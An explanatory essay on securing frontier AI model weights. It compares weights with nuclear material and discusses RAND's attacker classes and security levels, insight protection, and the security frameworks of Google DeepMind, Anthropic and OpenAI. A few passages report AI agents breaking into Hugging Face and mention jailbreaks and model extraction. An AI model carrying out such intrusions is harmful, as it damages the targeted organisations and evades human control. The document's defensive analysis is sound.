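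The developer can instead record events, such as who opened the file and how much data left the network. These records are useful, but if they miss the copying, or the intruder alters them, no later check of the stock will reveal it, whereas a nuclear site's next inventory may still find a theft that every sensor missed. Slow theft is especially hard to detect. The employee with the plutonium leaves a larger shortfall every week, but a researcher who sends out 1% of the weights each week leaves none, so the developer would have to add up small flows of data over nearly two years to notice.

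Quantity thresholds also stop being useful. A plant can move out of Category I by keeping less than 2 kilograms of plutonium. A developer that deletes nine of its ten copies of the weights removes nine targets, which is worth doing, but the remaining copy needs as much protection as before because a thief needs only one and can easily duplicate it. Perhaps the closest equivalent to a small quantity is a fragment of the file. If a developer stores fragments on separate machines with separate administrators, one breach may yield a part that doesn't work by itself. This only helps if no single account can collect all the fragments.

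The IAEA's categories also depend on the type of material, and this principle carries over to model weights. Ten kilograms of highly enriched uranium require much more protection than the same amount of slightly enriched uranium. Similarly, two weight files of the same size can require very different protection if only one belongs to a model with dangerous capabilities.

The timing rule still works until the copy is complete. If a copy takes four and a half hours to send, as in the earlier two-terabyte example, an alarm after one hour leaves three and a half hours to cut the connection. Developers can act faster than guards because software can close a connection in seconds, but deciding whether to close it is difficult. An automatic cut-off that responds to every unusual transfer would interrupt customers and research, and someone would soon switch it off. If a person has to check the alarm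 first, that check may not happen until morning.

Police can pursue stolen plutonium, and recovering it solves most of the problem. If they seize a computer holding stolen model weights, however, they cannot tell whether other copies exist. A late response can still fix the vulnerability, protect the next model and warn other developers, but it can't undo the theft. Developers therefore have to rely mostly on prevention, whereas nuclear sites can also rely on recovery.

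Attackers can also try more often. Raiders who fail at a nuclear plant will probably end up dead or in prison, while a hacker in another country can try again the next week by another route. If a defence stops 98% of attempts, as in the earlier example, and ten attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A defender would learn from the failed attempts it noticed, so this estimate is too high for attackers who are detected and about right for those who leave no trace.

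### What favours the defender of weights

Model files have some security advantages over plutonium. A developer can encrypt a file so that it is useless to anyone without the key, then restore it at any time, which is not possible with plutonium. The developer must then protect the key, which is tiny and easy to carry but can be kept in hardware designed never to release it. Encryption offers less protection while the model is running, because it runs on decrypted weights.

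A developer also has more freedom to choose who can access the weights. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, says in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work in the labs does not require permission to read the full weights. The strictest isolation would then apply only to small groups of staff. The size of the file also makes the weights harder to steal, but only if the developer restricts how fast data can leave.

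The thief then needs chips to run the model. A trillion-weight model shrunk to half a terabyte needs at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so one server with eight of them could hold it, with some room for the working data. Many companies rent out such servers. At two bytes per weight, the same model needs at least 25 chips. A teenager with a gaming computer could not meet these requirements, but a well-funded criminal group or a state could. Getting help with a single attack takes little hardware, far less than serving millions of users or running thousands of copies at once.

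This barrier also weakens with time, as the radiation around spent fuel does. New chips have more memory, and better compression lets a given model run on fewer of them. A developer that relaxes its protection because the weights are hard to run would have to revisit that decision every year or so.

### How long protection has to hold

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, while a closed AI model's lead over open models lasts for months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the lag at four to seven months for two Chinese open-weight models on cyber tasks.

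Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January and releases it in March. If open models take four to seven months from the release to catch up, a comparable model will become available for anyone to download between July and October. A thief who copies the weights in January gets a head start of six to nine months, while one who waits until summer gets very little. On this view, a developer needs intense security for less than a year per model and could then move its protections to the next one, which would be much more manageable than guarding nuclear material.

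The argument holds fairly well for a rival company or state that wants to catch up, since it gains little from stealing a model like those that others release for free. It may still want the newest model, so the developer has to keep protecting each new one. Even a few months of protection at the start are valuable, because defenders can use them to find and repair software flaws before attackers have an equally capable model.

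It works less well for a thief who wants to do harm, because the release of a better model does not make the old one less dangerous. The danger falls only when defences improve. A model that can guide someone through attacks on hospital computers can still do so three years later at any hospital that has not repaired the weaknesses.

Once anyone can download open weights with the same dangerous capability, guarding an older closed model prevents little additional harm, although the danger remains. But how far open models lag behind closed ones in general ability, or even in cyber ability, may not predict how far they lag in every hazardous skill. For example, if an open model's developers removed material on pathogens from its training data, it could match a closed model at programming and still be well behind it in biology.

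The measured lag also depends on how well closed models are protected today. If some open models have caught up partly by learning from the outputs of closed ones, better protection could lengthen the lag. A four-month lag is therefore weak evidence that protection is pointless.

A sensible rule would require the developer to guard a model and its backups, however old, until others can get the same dangerous capabilities elsewhere or society has adapted to them. That may take only months for most models, but it could take many years for a model with a rare and severe capability, and nobody can predict the date.

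### Closer analogues than plutonium

Other secrets share more of the properties of weights, because thieves can copy them as well.

| Asset | Does theft leave the owner short? | Can the owner cancel a stolen copy? | What the thief still needs | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Yes | No, but police may recover it | Skill and equipment to build a weapon | Thousands of years |
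| Cryptographic key | No | Usually, by replacing the key | Access to a system that accepts it | Until the owner replaces it |
| Classified weapon design | No | No | Nuclear material and engineering | Decades |
| Pathogen sequence | No | No | Synthetic DNA, a laboratory and skill | Until good defences exist |
| Model weights | No | No | Chips and working code | Months as a lead, longer as a danger |

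Cryptographic keys are the closest comparison to model weights in how a theft would look to the owner. A thief can copy a key and leave the original in place, as happened with Microsoft's signing key. But an owner can revoke a stolen key, and keys are also much easier to use safely. Nevo explains in AI Frontiers that, after decades of trial and error, engineers know a key can sign or decrypt 100 million times without being revealed. Nobody has similar assurance about the weights of a model that answers questions over the internet. Researchers have already extracted part of one of OpenAI's models by sending it queries.

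Classified weapon designs are a better guide to the consequences. A state cannot cancel a stolen design, and rival states will spend years trying to get one. During the Second World War, the US government kept its bomb designers behind fences at Los Alamos and controlled their contact with the outside world. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, still passed bomb secrets to Soviet intelligence. The fences gave little protection against him because he was a trusted colleague who already knew the design.

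Yet a leaked weapon design does less damage than it might, because the thief still needs plutonium or enriched uranium. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, write that a non-state group might be able to build a crude device from public information, so the main bottleneck is access to the material. Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), which drew on the same series of expert workshops, makes the same point. Nuclear security can survive the loss of much information because guards still control the material. For someone who has stolen model weights, the only remaining barrier is the need for chips, which are sold around the world for many legitimate uses.

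In 2005, scientists finished publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. No authority can withdraw a pathogen sequence once it is public, so protection has moved to the later steps needed to make the pathogen, and many companies that make synthetic DNA check what their customers order. The AI equivalent would be for companies that rent out chips to check who their customers are and what they run. This could hinder a criminal group with a stolen model, but it would barely affect a state with its own data centres.

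Of these, the classified design is probably the closest analogue to model weights. But nobody can memorise a trillion numbers, so a spy has to move a file, which gives the defender something to look for. Another difference is that a weapon design can stay in a safe for years, while a commercial model runs day and night on thousands of machines, and the number of places it can be stolen from grows with the number of customers.

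### Carrying the method over to weights

Describing the likely attacker in advance also works well for model weights, and may be even more useful there than for plutonium, because a developer may never notice a theft it did not plan for, while guards at a plant would probably notice a raid even if nobody had described it beforehand. Because the probability of an attack is hard to estimate, the IAEA lets planners assume that someone will attempt one and compare defences by how likely each is to stop it. A developer can do the same without waiting for the first confirmed theft of frontier weights. Its description of the attacker would need to include foreign intelligence services, which the rules for US reactors leave out.

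The details of the threat description could stay secret, as the NRC's do, with a public outline that lets customers and lawmakers judge whether the developer is preparing for capable enough attackers. The description also needs regular review. The NRC has reviewed its own since 1979, and the abilities of attackers on AI companies are changing faster than those of armed raiders.

Layered security is useful for model weights as well as nuclear sites, but its main purpose changes. Successive barriers at a nuclear site give guards time to respond, while layers around weights are mainly meant to make a thief defeat several measures that do not share a weakness. If one administrator can switch off the encryption, the export limits and the logs, those three measures work as a single layer. The IAEA recommends making layers independent and equally strong on every route. It also warns that staff may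 find ways around security that makes their work too difficult. For example, an AI researcher who needs two signatures for every small experiment will be tempted to keep a private copy of the weights.

Live testing transfers most directly to model weights and is easier with files. Testers can try to steal a dummy file of the same size and format as the weights, so a successful attack shows the weakness without putting the real model at risk. They can repeat the attempt from different starting points and after every large change to the network. The early results of live testing at nuclear plants are a good reason to test before trusting any certificate.

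Such a test imitates the attacker much less realistically than the NRC's exercises do. A few dozen trained people can imitate an armed raid fairly well in an evening, but no company can hire testers who come as close to imitating a major intelligence service, which AI Frontiers describes as having upwards of 1,000 people and running operations for years. Testers can get closer by starting partway through the attack, as in the earlier example where they received a researcher's laptop and password. The developer could also give them a previously unknown flaw in a supplier's software, which a state could plausibly find or buy, and see how much of the defence still works.

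## Defining the attacker: RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out the five-level scale commonly used for the security of model weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a separate effort to write a standard for the top level, takes its name from this scale. RAND's approach resembles a design basis threat, except that RAND describes five attackers publicly and leaves each developer to decide which of them it needs to stop.

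RAND had no recorded thefts of closed frontier weights to study, so it relied on published accounts of attacks on other systems and on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen of the experts worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Two were specialists in insider threats, and the rest came from government, the security industry and independent AI research.

### Five classes of attacker

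RAND calls its classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each describes a single operation rather than a person or a country. A skilled hacking group counts as OC3 when it spends months on one target, but as OC2 when it goes after whoever is easiest to steal from.

| Class | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget | Starting advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
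| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state agency | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
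| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

OC3 also includes insiders, such as senior researchers, who have far less money and expertise than a syndicate but already have access to sensitive systems.

The figures are rough upper limits, and the gaps between them are uneven. An operation with $50 million is well beyond OC4, so it belongs in OC5, though its budget is a twentieth of that class's maximum. A developer that can stop OC4 operations therefore can't assume that it would stop every operation with a budget under $1 billion.

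The budgets also make state attacks look cheaper than they are. Ten million dollars divided among 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which would barely cover their pay. The sum is realistic only because the state has already paid for its tools and can reuse them. For this reason, RAND warns against judging security by what it would cost to build an attack from scratch.

### From attack routes to security levels

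RAND then lists 38 "attack vectors", or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing people's credentials, undermining the access-control system, and going around it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual ways into data or networks, physical access, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and planting a spy on the staff. RAND included most vectors because it found evidence of their use in real attacks. It included a few because experts considered them likely or knew of cases that were not public.

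For each vector, RAND estimated how likely one operation from each class would be to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't obtain them. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point raises that range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%.

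Two vectors show how the scores work. The first is to exploit a known flaw in software that the victim has failed to update. The breach of LastPass, which makes a password manager, began with a flaw of this kind in a media program on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a fix had come out. The second is a side-channel attack, which picks up information that equipment gives off unintentionally, for example as electromagnetic signals. RAND scores them as follows:

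| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws in software without the latest updates | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

RAND puts a measure against an attack vector in the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1 on that vector. Even amateurs score 3 on outdated software, so managing updates is part of SL1, and the updates must become more frequent up to SL3. No attacker below OC4 scores above 1 on side channels, so protection against the simplest side-channel attacks on the weight store starts at SL4, and SL5 adds more advanced measures. Any decent generic baseline would include software updates, but it would probably omit protection against signals leaking from the developer's machines unless its writers had a state attacker in mind.

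A score of 1 still allows up to a one-in-five chance, so it doesn't rule out an attack. The number of vectors that only states can manage is somewhat uncertain. RAND gives eight in the text and "about a dozen" in a summary figure, while nine rows of the table fit the description.

Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker. A system at SL1 can likely stop OC1, and so on up to SL4, which can likely stop most OC4 operations. The wording for SL5 is weaker and requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most OC5 operations. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would require new hardware and probably help from the national security community.

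RAND gives each level a benchmark, a list of the measures it estimates to be the minimum. Each list includes the measures from the levels below. SL1 is mostly ordinary good practice, such as multifactor login and control over who can access sensitive files. At SL2 the developer keeps weights off laptops and brings in outside reviewers. At SL3 the developer has to plan for dishonest staff and have two independent layers of security, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 eight, with the stored weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use.

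These lists also include generic standards. SL3 includes NIST's SP 800-171, a set of requirements for contractors that handle sensitive government information, and SL4 includes FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services. Each is one item among dozens. A developer that already complies with one can count that towards the level, but RAND evidently did not think compliance alone would keep out the attacker that the level is meant to stop.

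### Why completing the list is not enough

Each security level is defined by the attacker a system can stop, and its benchmark is RAND's preliminary estimate of the measures needed to do so. RAND describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A developer could reach a level using different measures, or adopt every listed measure and still fall short.

A lab could install everything listed for SL3 and still have a forgotten copy of the weights on an old test server. A criminal group that found the server could steal the weights without breaching the main store. The benchmark calls for monitoring copies, so the lab may have done this badly, but an inventory of installed measures would not show this. The attacker may also use a method that is missing from the list. RAND assumes that some attackers, especially states, have such methods.

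The scores alone can't show whether a lab has reached a security level, because they describe attacks on a company with SL1 security. They indicate which attacks to worry about, but not how much the SL3 or SL4 measures reduce an attack's chance of success. RAND relied on repeated consultation with its experts to judge that.

Estimates for single vectors are also hard to convert into the chance of a theft. If a thief must complete three steps and has a 60% chance at each, the whole attack succeeds about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If the thief can try five independent routes of that kind, the chance that at least one works is about 70%. The table doesn't show how many routes a particular lab leaves open, so the lab has to work that out for itself.

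"Likely" also leaves room for disagreement because RAND attaches no number to it. Two people could agree that a lab has reached SL4 and still have very different expectations about whether it will lose its weights. If an SL4 system stops 90% of OC4 operations and faces five independent ones in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. RAND thinks the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 operations of this size a year, though these are spread over all their targets.

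### How good are the estimates?

The scores are expert judgements, and RAND's method of collecting them has some weaknesses. RAND showed experts its tentative scores, and experts tend to stay near a number they have already seen. It encouraged them to concentrate on the scores they thought were wrong, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors. An expert who skipped a vector may have agreed with its score or just lacked time. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the published scores are a rough centre of opinion rather than true averages.

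More worryingly, the experts disagreed about state attackers, though their views were fairly close on OC1 to OC3 and on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Most of the money spent on SL4 and SL5 is wasted if the first group is right, whereas a developer that reaches SL5 will have false confidence in its security if the second is. The scale is therefore least reliable at its top levels, where a generic programme also gives the least guidance.

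The experts also disagreed about particular measures. Some said that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. They disagreed just as strongly about limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The most controversial measures were those that would greatly reduce productivity. Many interviewees worked for companies that would lose this productivity, and security specialists have professional reasons to recommend more security, so the experts' views could be biased in both directions.

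RAND took some precautions against plain error. It rejected claims that an attack was infeasible for a class of attacker when there was evidence of attackers in that class carrying it out, and it published real examples so that readers could check its reasoning. RAND also explains that a table built only from known attacks would underestimate states, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of top state operations they knew of had never become public. Expert judgement is probably the best available source for OC5, but it is still weak evidence, and a developer should treat a score of 2 or 3 in that column as a reason to investigate.

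### Attackers who use AI

RAND measures attackers by their people, time and money, and AI changes how much an attacker can do with each. A hacker who previously needed a specialist to write malicious software or search a program for flaws can increasingly get that help from a model. At Hugging Face, AI agents carried out the break-in themselves. One person with a few thousand dollars may soon be able to run an operation that would have taken ten professionals in 2024.

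RAND's definitions still apply when attackers use AI tools, because RAND classes an operation by comparing its overall capability with that of a human team. If a lone hacker with AI tools is as capable as ten professionals with a million dollars, the operation is OC3, whatever it cost. SL3 still means that the system can likely stop it. But more people can now mount such an attack, so a lab that chose SL2 because few syndicates were interested in it might have to reconsider.

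The scores and benchmarks are much more vulnerable to this. RAND presents the scores as estimates of current feasibility and marks seven vectors whose nature could change very rapidly: social engineering (tricking people into helping), password cracking and all five attacks specific to AI. One of the five is model extraction, which means reconstructing weights by sending the model queries. RAND gives everyone below OC4 a score of 1 for it, although the researchers who extracted part of an OpenAI model did not have a state's resources. Extracting part of a model is far from extracting all of it, but the result suggests that the score should be reviewed.

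AI also helps defenders, for instance by finding flaws before attackers do, so more capable attackers won't necessarily commit more thefts. But a developer can't keep claiming a security level based on a list from 2024. It has to reassess what an attacker of that class can do today and whether its defences still hold.

### Insiders and intruders on one scale

RAND ranks attackers on a single scale, where each class has all the capabilities of the classes below it. Insiders fit badly on this scale. A disgruntled researcher may have permission to use the model but know nothing about hacking, while a criminal gang can hack but has no such access. Background checks and limits on what each employee can do help against the researcher. They do much less about a flaw in an internet-facing server, although the limits also restrict a gang that steals an employee's login.

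RAND acknowledges this but puts both in OC3 because robust defence against either costs about the same and the measures partly overlap. The SL3 benchmark includes the measures for both. RAND is similarly cautious in its OC3 scores, rating each attack by the member of the class who is best at it. In effect, the scores describe a criminal gang with an employee's access. Such an attacker is plausible, because gangs do bribe employees, and bribery scores 4 for OC3.

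A single security level doesn't show where a lab is weak. A lab that could stop most state hackers working remotely but lets 200 researchers copy the weights would fall short of SL3. That rating would be correct, but it wouldn't show that most of the problem is insider access. The threat model for SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A lab could therefore honestly report SL2 even if any of those researchers could steal the weights.

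Separate ratings for outside attackers and insiders would give customers and regulators a better picture, but a single number is easier to use in a law or company policy. RAND suggests that organisations adapt its classes to the threats they expect, which security teams can do by going back to the individual attack vectors. Customers and regulators are at greater risk of being misled by a single number because it may be all they see.

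The scale also focuses mainly on foreign states operating in secret. RAND notes that a developer faces a significantly harder task if its own country's intelligence services are willing to act against companies at home. A domestic government may be able to send armed officers, and the benchmarks offer little protection against that.

### Policy and enforcement

Several items in the benchmarks are policies. For example, SL2 calls for stringent rules on remote work, and SL4 calls for a security team with the power to refuse compromises. A company can quickly write both into a handbook, where an assessor will find them, but reading the handbook won't show the assessor whether the security team would prevail in a dispute a week before a product launch.

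A system that enforces its policy perfectly can still leak files if the policy is too permissive. If the rules let any approved researcher export a file to a partner company, the system will let a spy with that approval do the same. Exceptions can also weaken a policy. SL5 requires a completely isolated network and also "strict limitation" of its external connections. Some connection is probably necessary to put data in or get results out, but a company under pressure could keep adding exceptions that each seem reasonable and still call the network isolated.

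RAND partly addresses this by recommending that, from SL3 up, software enforce security rules wherever possible, so that they don't depend on staff remembering them. SL3 also requires security testing by an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code, including tests of what an insider could do. SL4 adds automated and manual attempts to get the weights out.

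These tests are the best answer to the objection, provided that the results count. Otherwise, a lab could meet the requirement to run an exercise even if the testers stole the dummy weights. A claim to have reached SL4 should depend on the test result and on whether the lab fixed the problems the testers found. At SL5, even a good result is limited evidence, because no hired team can match an OC5 operation.

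### Protecting algorithmic insights

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five attacker categories to the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to build, which is most of what developers mean by know-how. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given performance. Unlike stolen weights, a stolen training method can improve every model the thief later trains, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

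Insights are hard to protect mainly because they can be tiny. If a lab lets only one gigabyte a day leave the systems that hold its weights, a two-terabyte file would take about 2,000 days, or five and a half years, to get out. But an employee could explain an important training trick in a short phone call. Insights are also spread across people, code and documents, so the lab can't lock them in one store as it can with weights.

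Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new, including drawing information out of employees in conversation, reading over someone's shoulder, and learning from former staff. These would rarely give anyone a copy of the weights, but any of them could reveal an insight.

A criminal group that bribes a researcher is carrying out an OC3 attack, whether it is after weights or insights. The lab can protect the weights by letting researchers run experiments through an interface that doesn't give them the file. An interface can't protect a training method that a researcher has to understand in order to improve it, so the lab has to limit which methods each person learns about. This practice, called compartmentalisation, is the central principle of the insight framework.

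Insight security becomes stricter over five levels, ISL1 to ISL5. At ISL2, teams informally share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 introduces formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and ISL4 separates the compartments with encryption. ISL5 bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, ends remote work on the insights, and adds travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

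Each level for insights builds on the corresponding level for weights, but a developer can aim for different levels for each. It might choose SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights if it thinks thieves are more interested in the weights. The two are not fully separate, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them.

Strict compartments could severely hamper research, because they prevent people from combining work in different areas, which is often where ideas come from. The benchmarks drew on a workshop in May 2025 and follow-up work with 20 experts, only one of whom RAND lists as having expertise in AI research. Security specialists were well placed to assess attacks, but they may have been less able to judge how much progress a lab would lose under ISL4 or ISL5. They also disagreed about advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielding against stray signals.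 Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the cost, while most of those from intelligence work considered them essential against states.

The experts gave yes-or-no answers about feasibility, and RAND combined these and converted them to a five-point scale. A middling score could therefore mean that half the experts thought an attack feasible, rather than that it would work about half the time, so it isn't directly comparable with a score for weights.

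The ordinary measures in a generic programme may do more to protect insights. The experts rated several attacks as feasible even for amateurs, including those that exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless former employees. A lab can guard against these attacks without a theory about a foreign intelligence service. Doing so won't stop such a service from recruiting someone who knows the method, but a lab has little reason to build soundproof rooms while amateurs can still get at its research notes.

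## Setting the level of security by what a model can do

The leading AI companies mostly base a model's level of protection on what it can do. They test each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and strengthen its protection once it passes a set threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls this an "if-then" commitment: if a model has a certain capability, then stricter safeguards against misuse and theft apply.

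The method combines features of both kinds of security programme. The asset's rating determines the level of protection, as in a generic programme, but some levels correspond to a class of attacker, so the developer is also choosing which attackers to stop. The method is also practical because a developer can test its own model but has to guess at the plans of foreign intelligence services.

### Google DeepMind's levels

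The April version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes the clearest link between capabilities and RAND's scale. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions, and recommends a security level for each. The framework uses "uplift" to mean help beyond what people could manage without generative AI.

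| Capability | Threshold | Level | Reason for more security | Reason for less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Uplift to people with low to medium resources, adding harm on a severe scale | 2+ | Some of these weapons are hard to defend against | The people who gain most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
| Cyberattack | Uplift with high-impact attacks, adding harm on a severe scale | 2+ | Well-resourced states may want the model | Automated defences and social adaptation can limit the harm |
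| Manipulation (exploratory) | Can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | Severe harm is possible | Harm comes more slowly, and social defences can work |
| Accelerated AI research | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 | A thief could go on to build more powerful models | The weights are only part of the system that speeds up research |
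| Automated AI research | Can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | 4 | A thief could quickly reach far greater capabilities | None that outweighs the danger, if the whole field does the same |

Google DeepMind created level 2+ by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's level 2. The additions may include background checks, a team that looks for insider threats, and mock attacks by skilled testers. Before April, the framework recommended level 2 for weapons uplift. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, describes the change as a stricter standard for all the misuse risks.

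Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals for each security level but not its lists of measures. This follows RAND's own advice, but it means an outsider cannot use a list to check whether the company meets a level. Google DeepMind's framework also requires less evidence about security than about safeguards on released models. The safeguards need a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, but for security the framework mentions only penetration tests and other assessments.

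### Whether the levels follow from the reasons

It is defensible to protect models that can speed up AI research more strongly than models that can help make biological weapons. A thief could use a model that speeds up AI research to reach other dangerous capabilities. Exploiting it also takes a lot of computing power, so the most likely thieves are states and large companies, which are harder to stop than a small terrorist group. The security levels themselves are less convincing than their order.

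The person who steals a model's weights need not be the person who uses them, though the argument about weapons uplift assumes so. An employee or a criminal group could steal the weights and post them online, as happened with LLaMA, and people who could never have broken into Google could then use them. Protection should therefore depend on the most capable thief who might leak the weights.

Level 2+ partly answers this objection because it covers insiders and wealthy criminals, but RAND's SL3 is designed to stop roughly the same attackers. Google DeepMind's level 3 would add measures to prevent exfiltration and to keep anyone from reaching the weights alone, both of which would help against a dishonest employee. The need to stop these attackers therefore seems to justify level 3, unless the extra measures cost too much.

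For cyberattack, Google DeepMind names states as possible thieves but recommends a security level that is not designed to stop them. It expects society to respond to a theft with automated defences and other changes, but people can't respond to a theft they don't know about. Defenders could still use the developer's model to repair their software, whether or not the model had been stolen, and that would work fairly well after its release. But a state that stole the model months before release could start attacking before most defenders had access.

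The reasons given better support the low security level for manipulation. If harm builds up slowly, people have more time to notice it and respond. Google DeepMind also says its understanding of this risk is at an early stage.

It is harder to explain why the framework ranks all three misuse risks equally. A model with biological capabilities may need more security because biological weapons are more difficult to defend against than software attacks, but one with cyber capabilities may need more because it attracts stronger thieves. These differences could cancel out, but the framework gives no estimates or weights to check this.

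Level 3 for accelerated research has a similar problem to the cyber level, because it is not designed to stop the states that could make the most use of such a model. Google DeepMind points out that much of the acceleration comes from the tools and workflows around the model. A thief would therefore gain less from the model alone, but a state with its own AI engineers could build many of those tools itself.

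Even level 4 may be too low for a model that can automate AI research. Stealing such a model would be worth a top-priority state operation, which is the kind of attack SL5 is meant to withstand. But SL5 was out of reach when RAND wrote its report, so level 4 may reflect what seemed achievable.

### Anthropic's plans and recommendations

Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets four capability thresholds. Three concern theft of the weights, among other dangers, and the fourth concerns sabotage by AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

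A model passes the lowest weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for such models, and recommends that the industry take precautions against opportunistic theft. The ASL scale is Anthropic's own and does not correspond exactly to RAND's.

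A model reaches the next threshold, which concerns novel weapons, if it can replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. In one column of its policy, Anthropic promises protection at least as strong as ASL-3 for such a model, but in the other it says that keeping the risk low across the industry would probably require something like RAND's SL4.

It also recommends roughly SL4 for a model that could replace all its developer's researchers at competitive cost, or whose contribution to research dramatically accelerates AI progress. At that point, developers should also be able to contain malicious insiders with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research and to log all critical AI development work, using AI to search the logs for threats, but it does not promise to reach SL4 by itself.

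Under the earlier policy, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement the required safeguards in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company dropped this commitment and turned SL4 into an industry-wide recommendation, but did not lower its existing protections. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace of AI development.

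That argument is strongest when rivals have equally capable models, because a thief who fails at one company can try the next. It is much weaker when one company has the best model, because better security there would stop the thief from getting something unavailable elsewhere. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this. The company commits to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The commitment holds until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead.

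### Attackers that Anthropic excludes

ASL-3 is meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's 186-page report. It does not cover sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can currently stop these attackers.

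Until May 2025, ASL-3 excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic then excluded all sophisticated insiders, which it defined broadly to include anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. In the example of 200 researchers who can copy the weights, all 200 would probably count as sophisticated insiders, so ASL-3 would not have to stop any of them.

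Anthropic gave two reasons. First, the biological threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and a universal jailbreak (one that works reliably) was more likely than theft to cause this. Second, it thought few employees could steal the weights, so employees added little to the risk. The first reason does not account for an insider who might publish the weights. The second may be right, but even a small chance of theft matters if the developer can never recall the weights.

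Anthropic found lists of controls too rigid, so its policy now defines future safeguards by the argument that a developer should be able to make and the attackers that the argument must address. This is closer to a threat-specific programme than Google DeepMind's table is. The required level of security can change even if the model doesn't, because an attacker bound by a credible international safety regime would not count as a threat to the weights. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may disagree about what makes an argument strong, and it would like third parties to judge.

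### OpenAI's framework under revision

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two thresholds. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a "Critical" model could open up new ones. High models need safeguards before release and must meet OpenAI's own standard for security controls. Critical models also need safeguards during development. A customer can learn from these ratings what a model can do, but not which thieves OpenAI expects to stop.

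In April 2025, OpenAI judged that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. Sixteen months later, it determined that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face by the time the company announced, on 18 August 2026, that it was rewriting its safety framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

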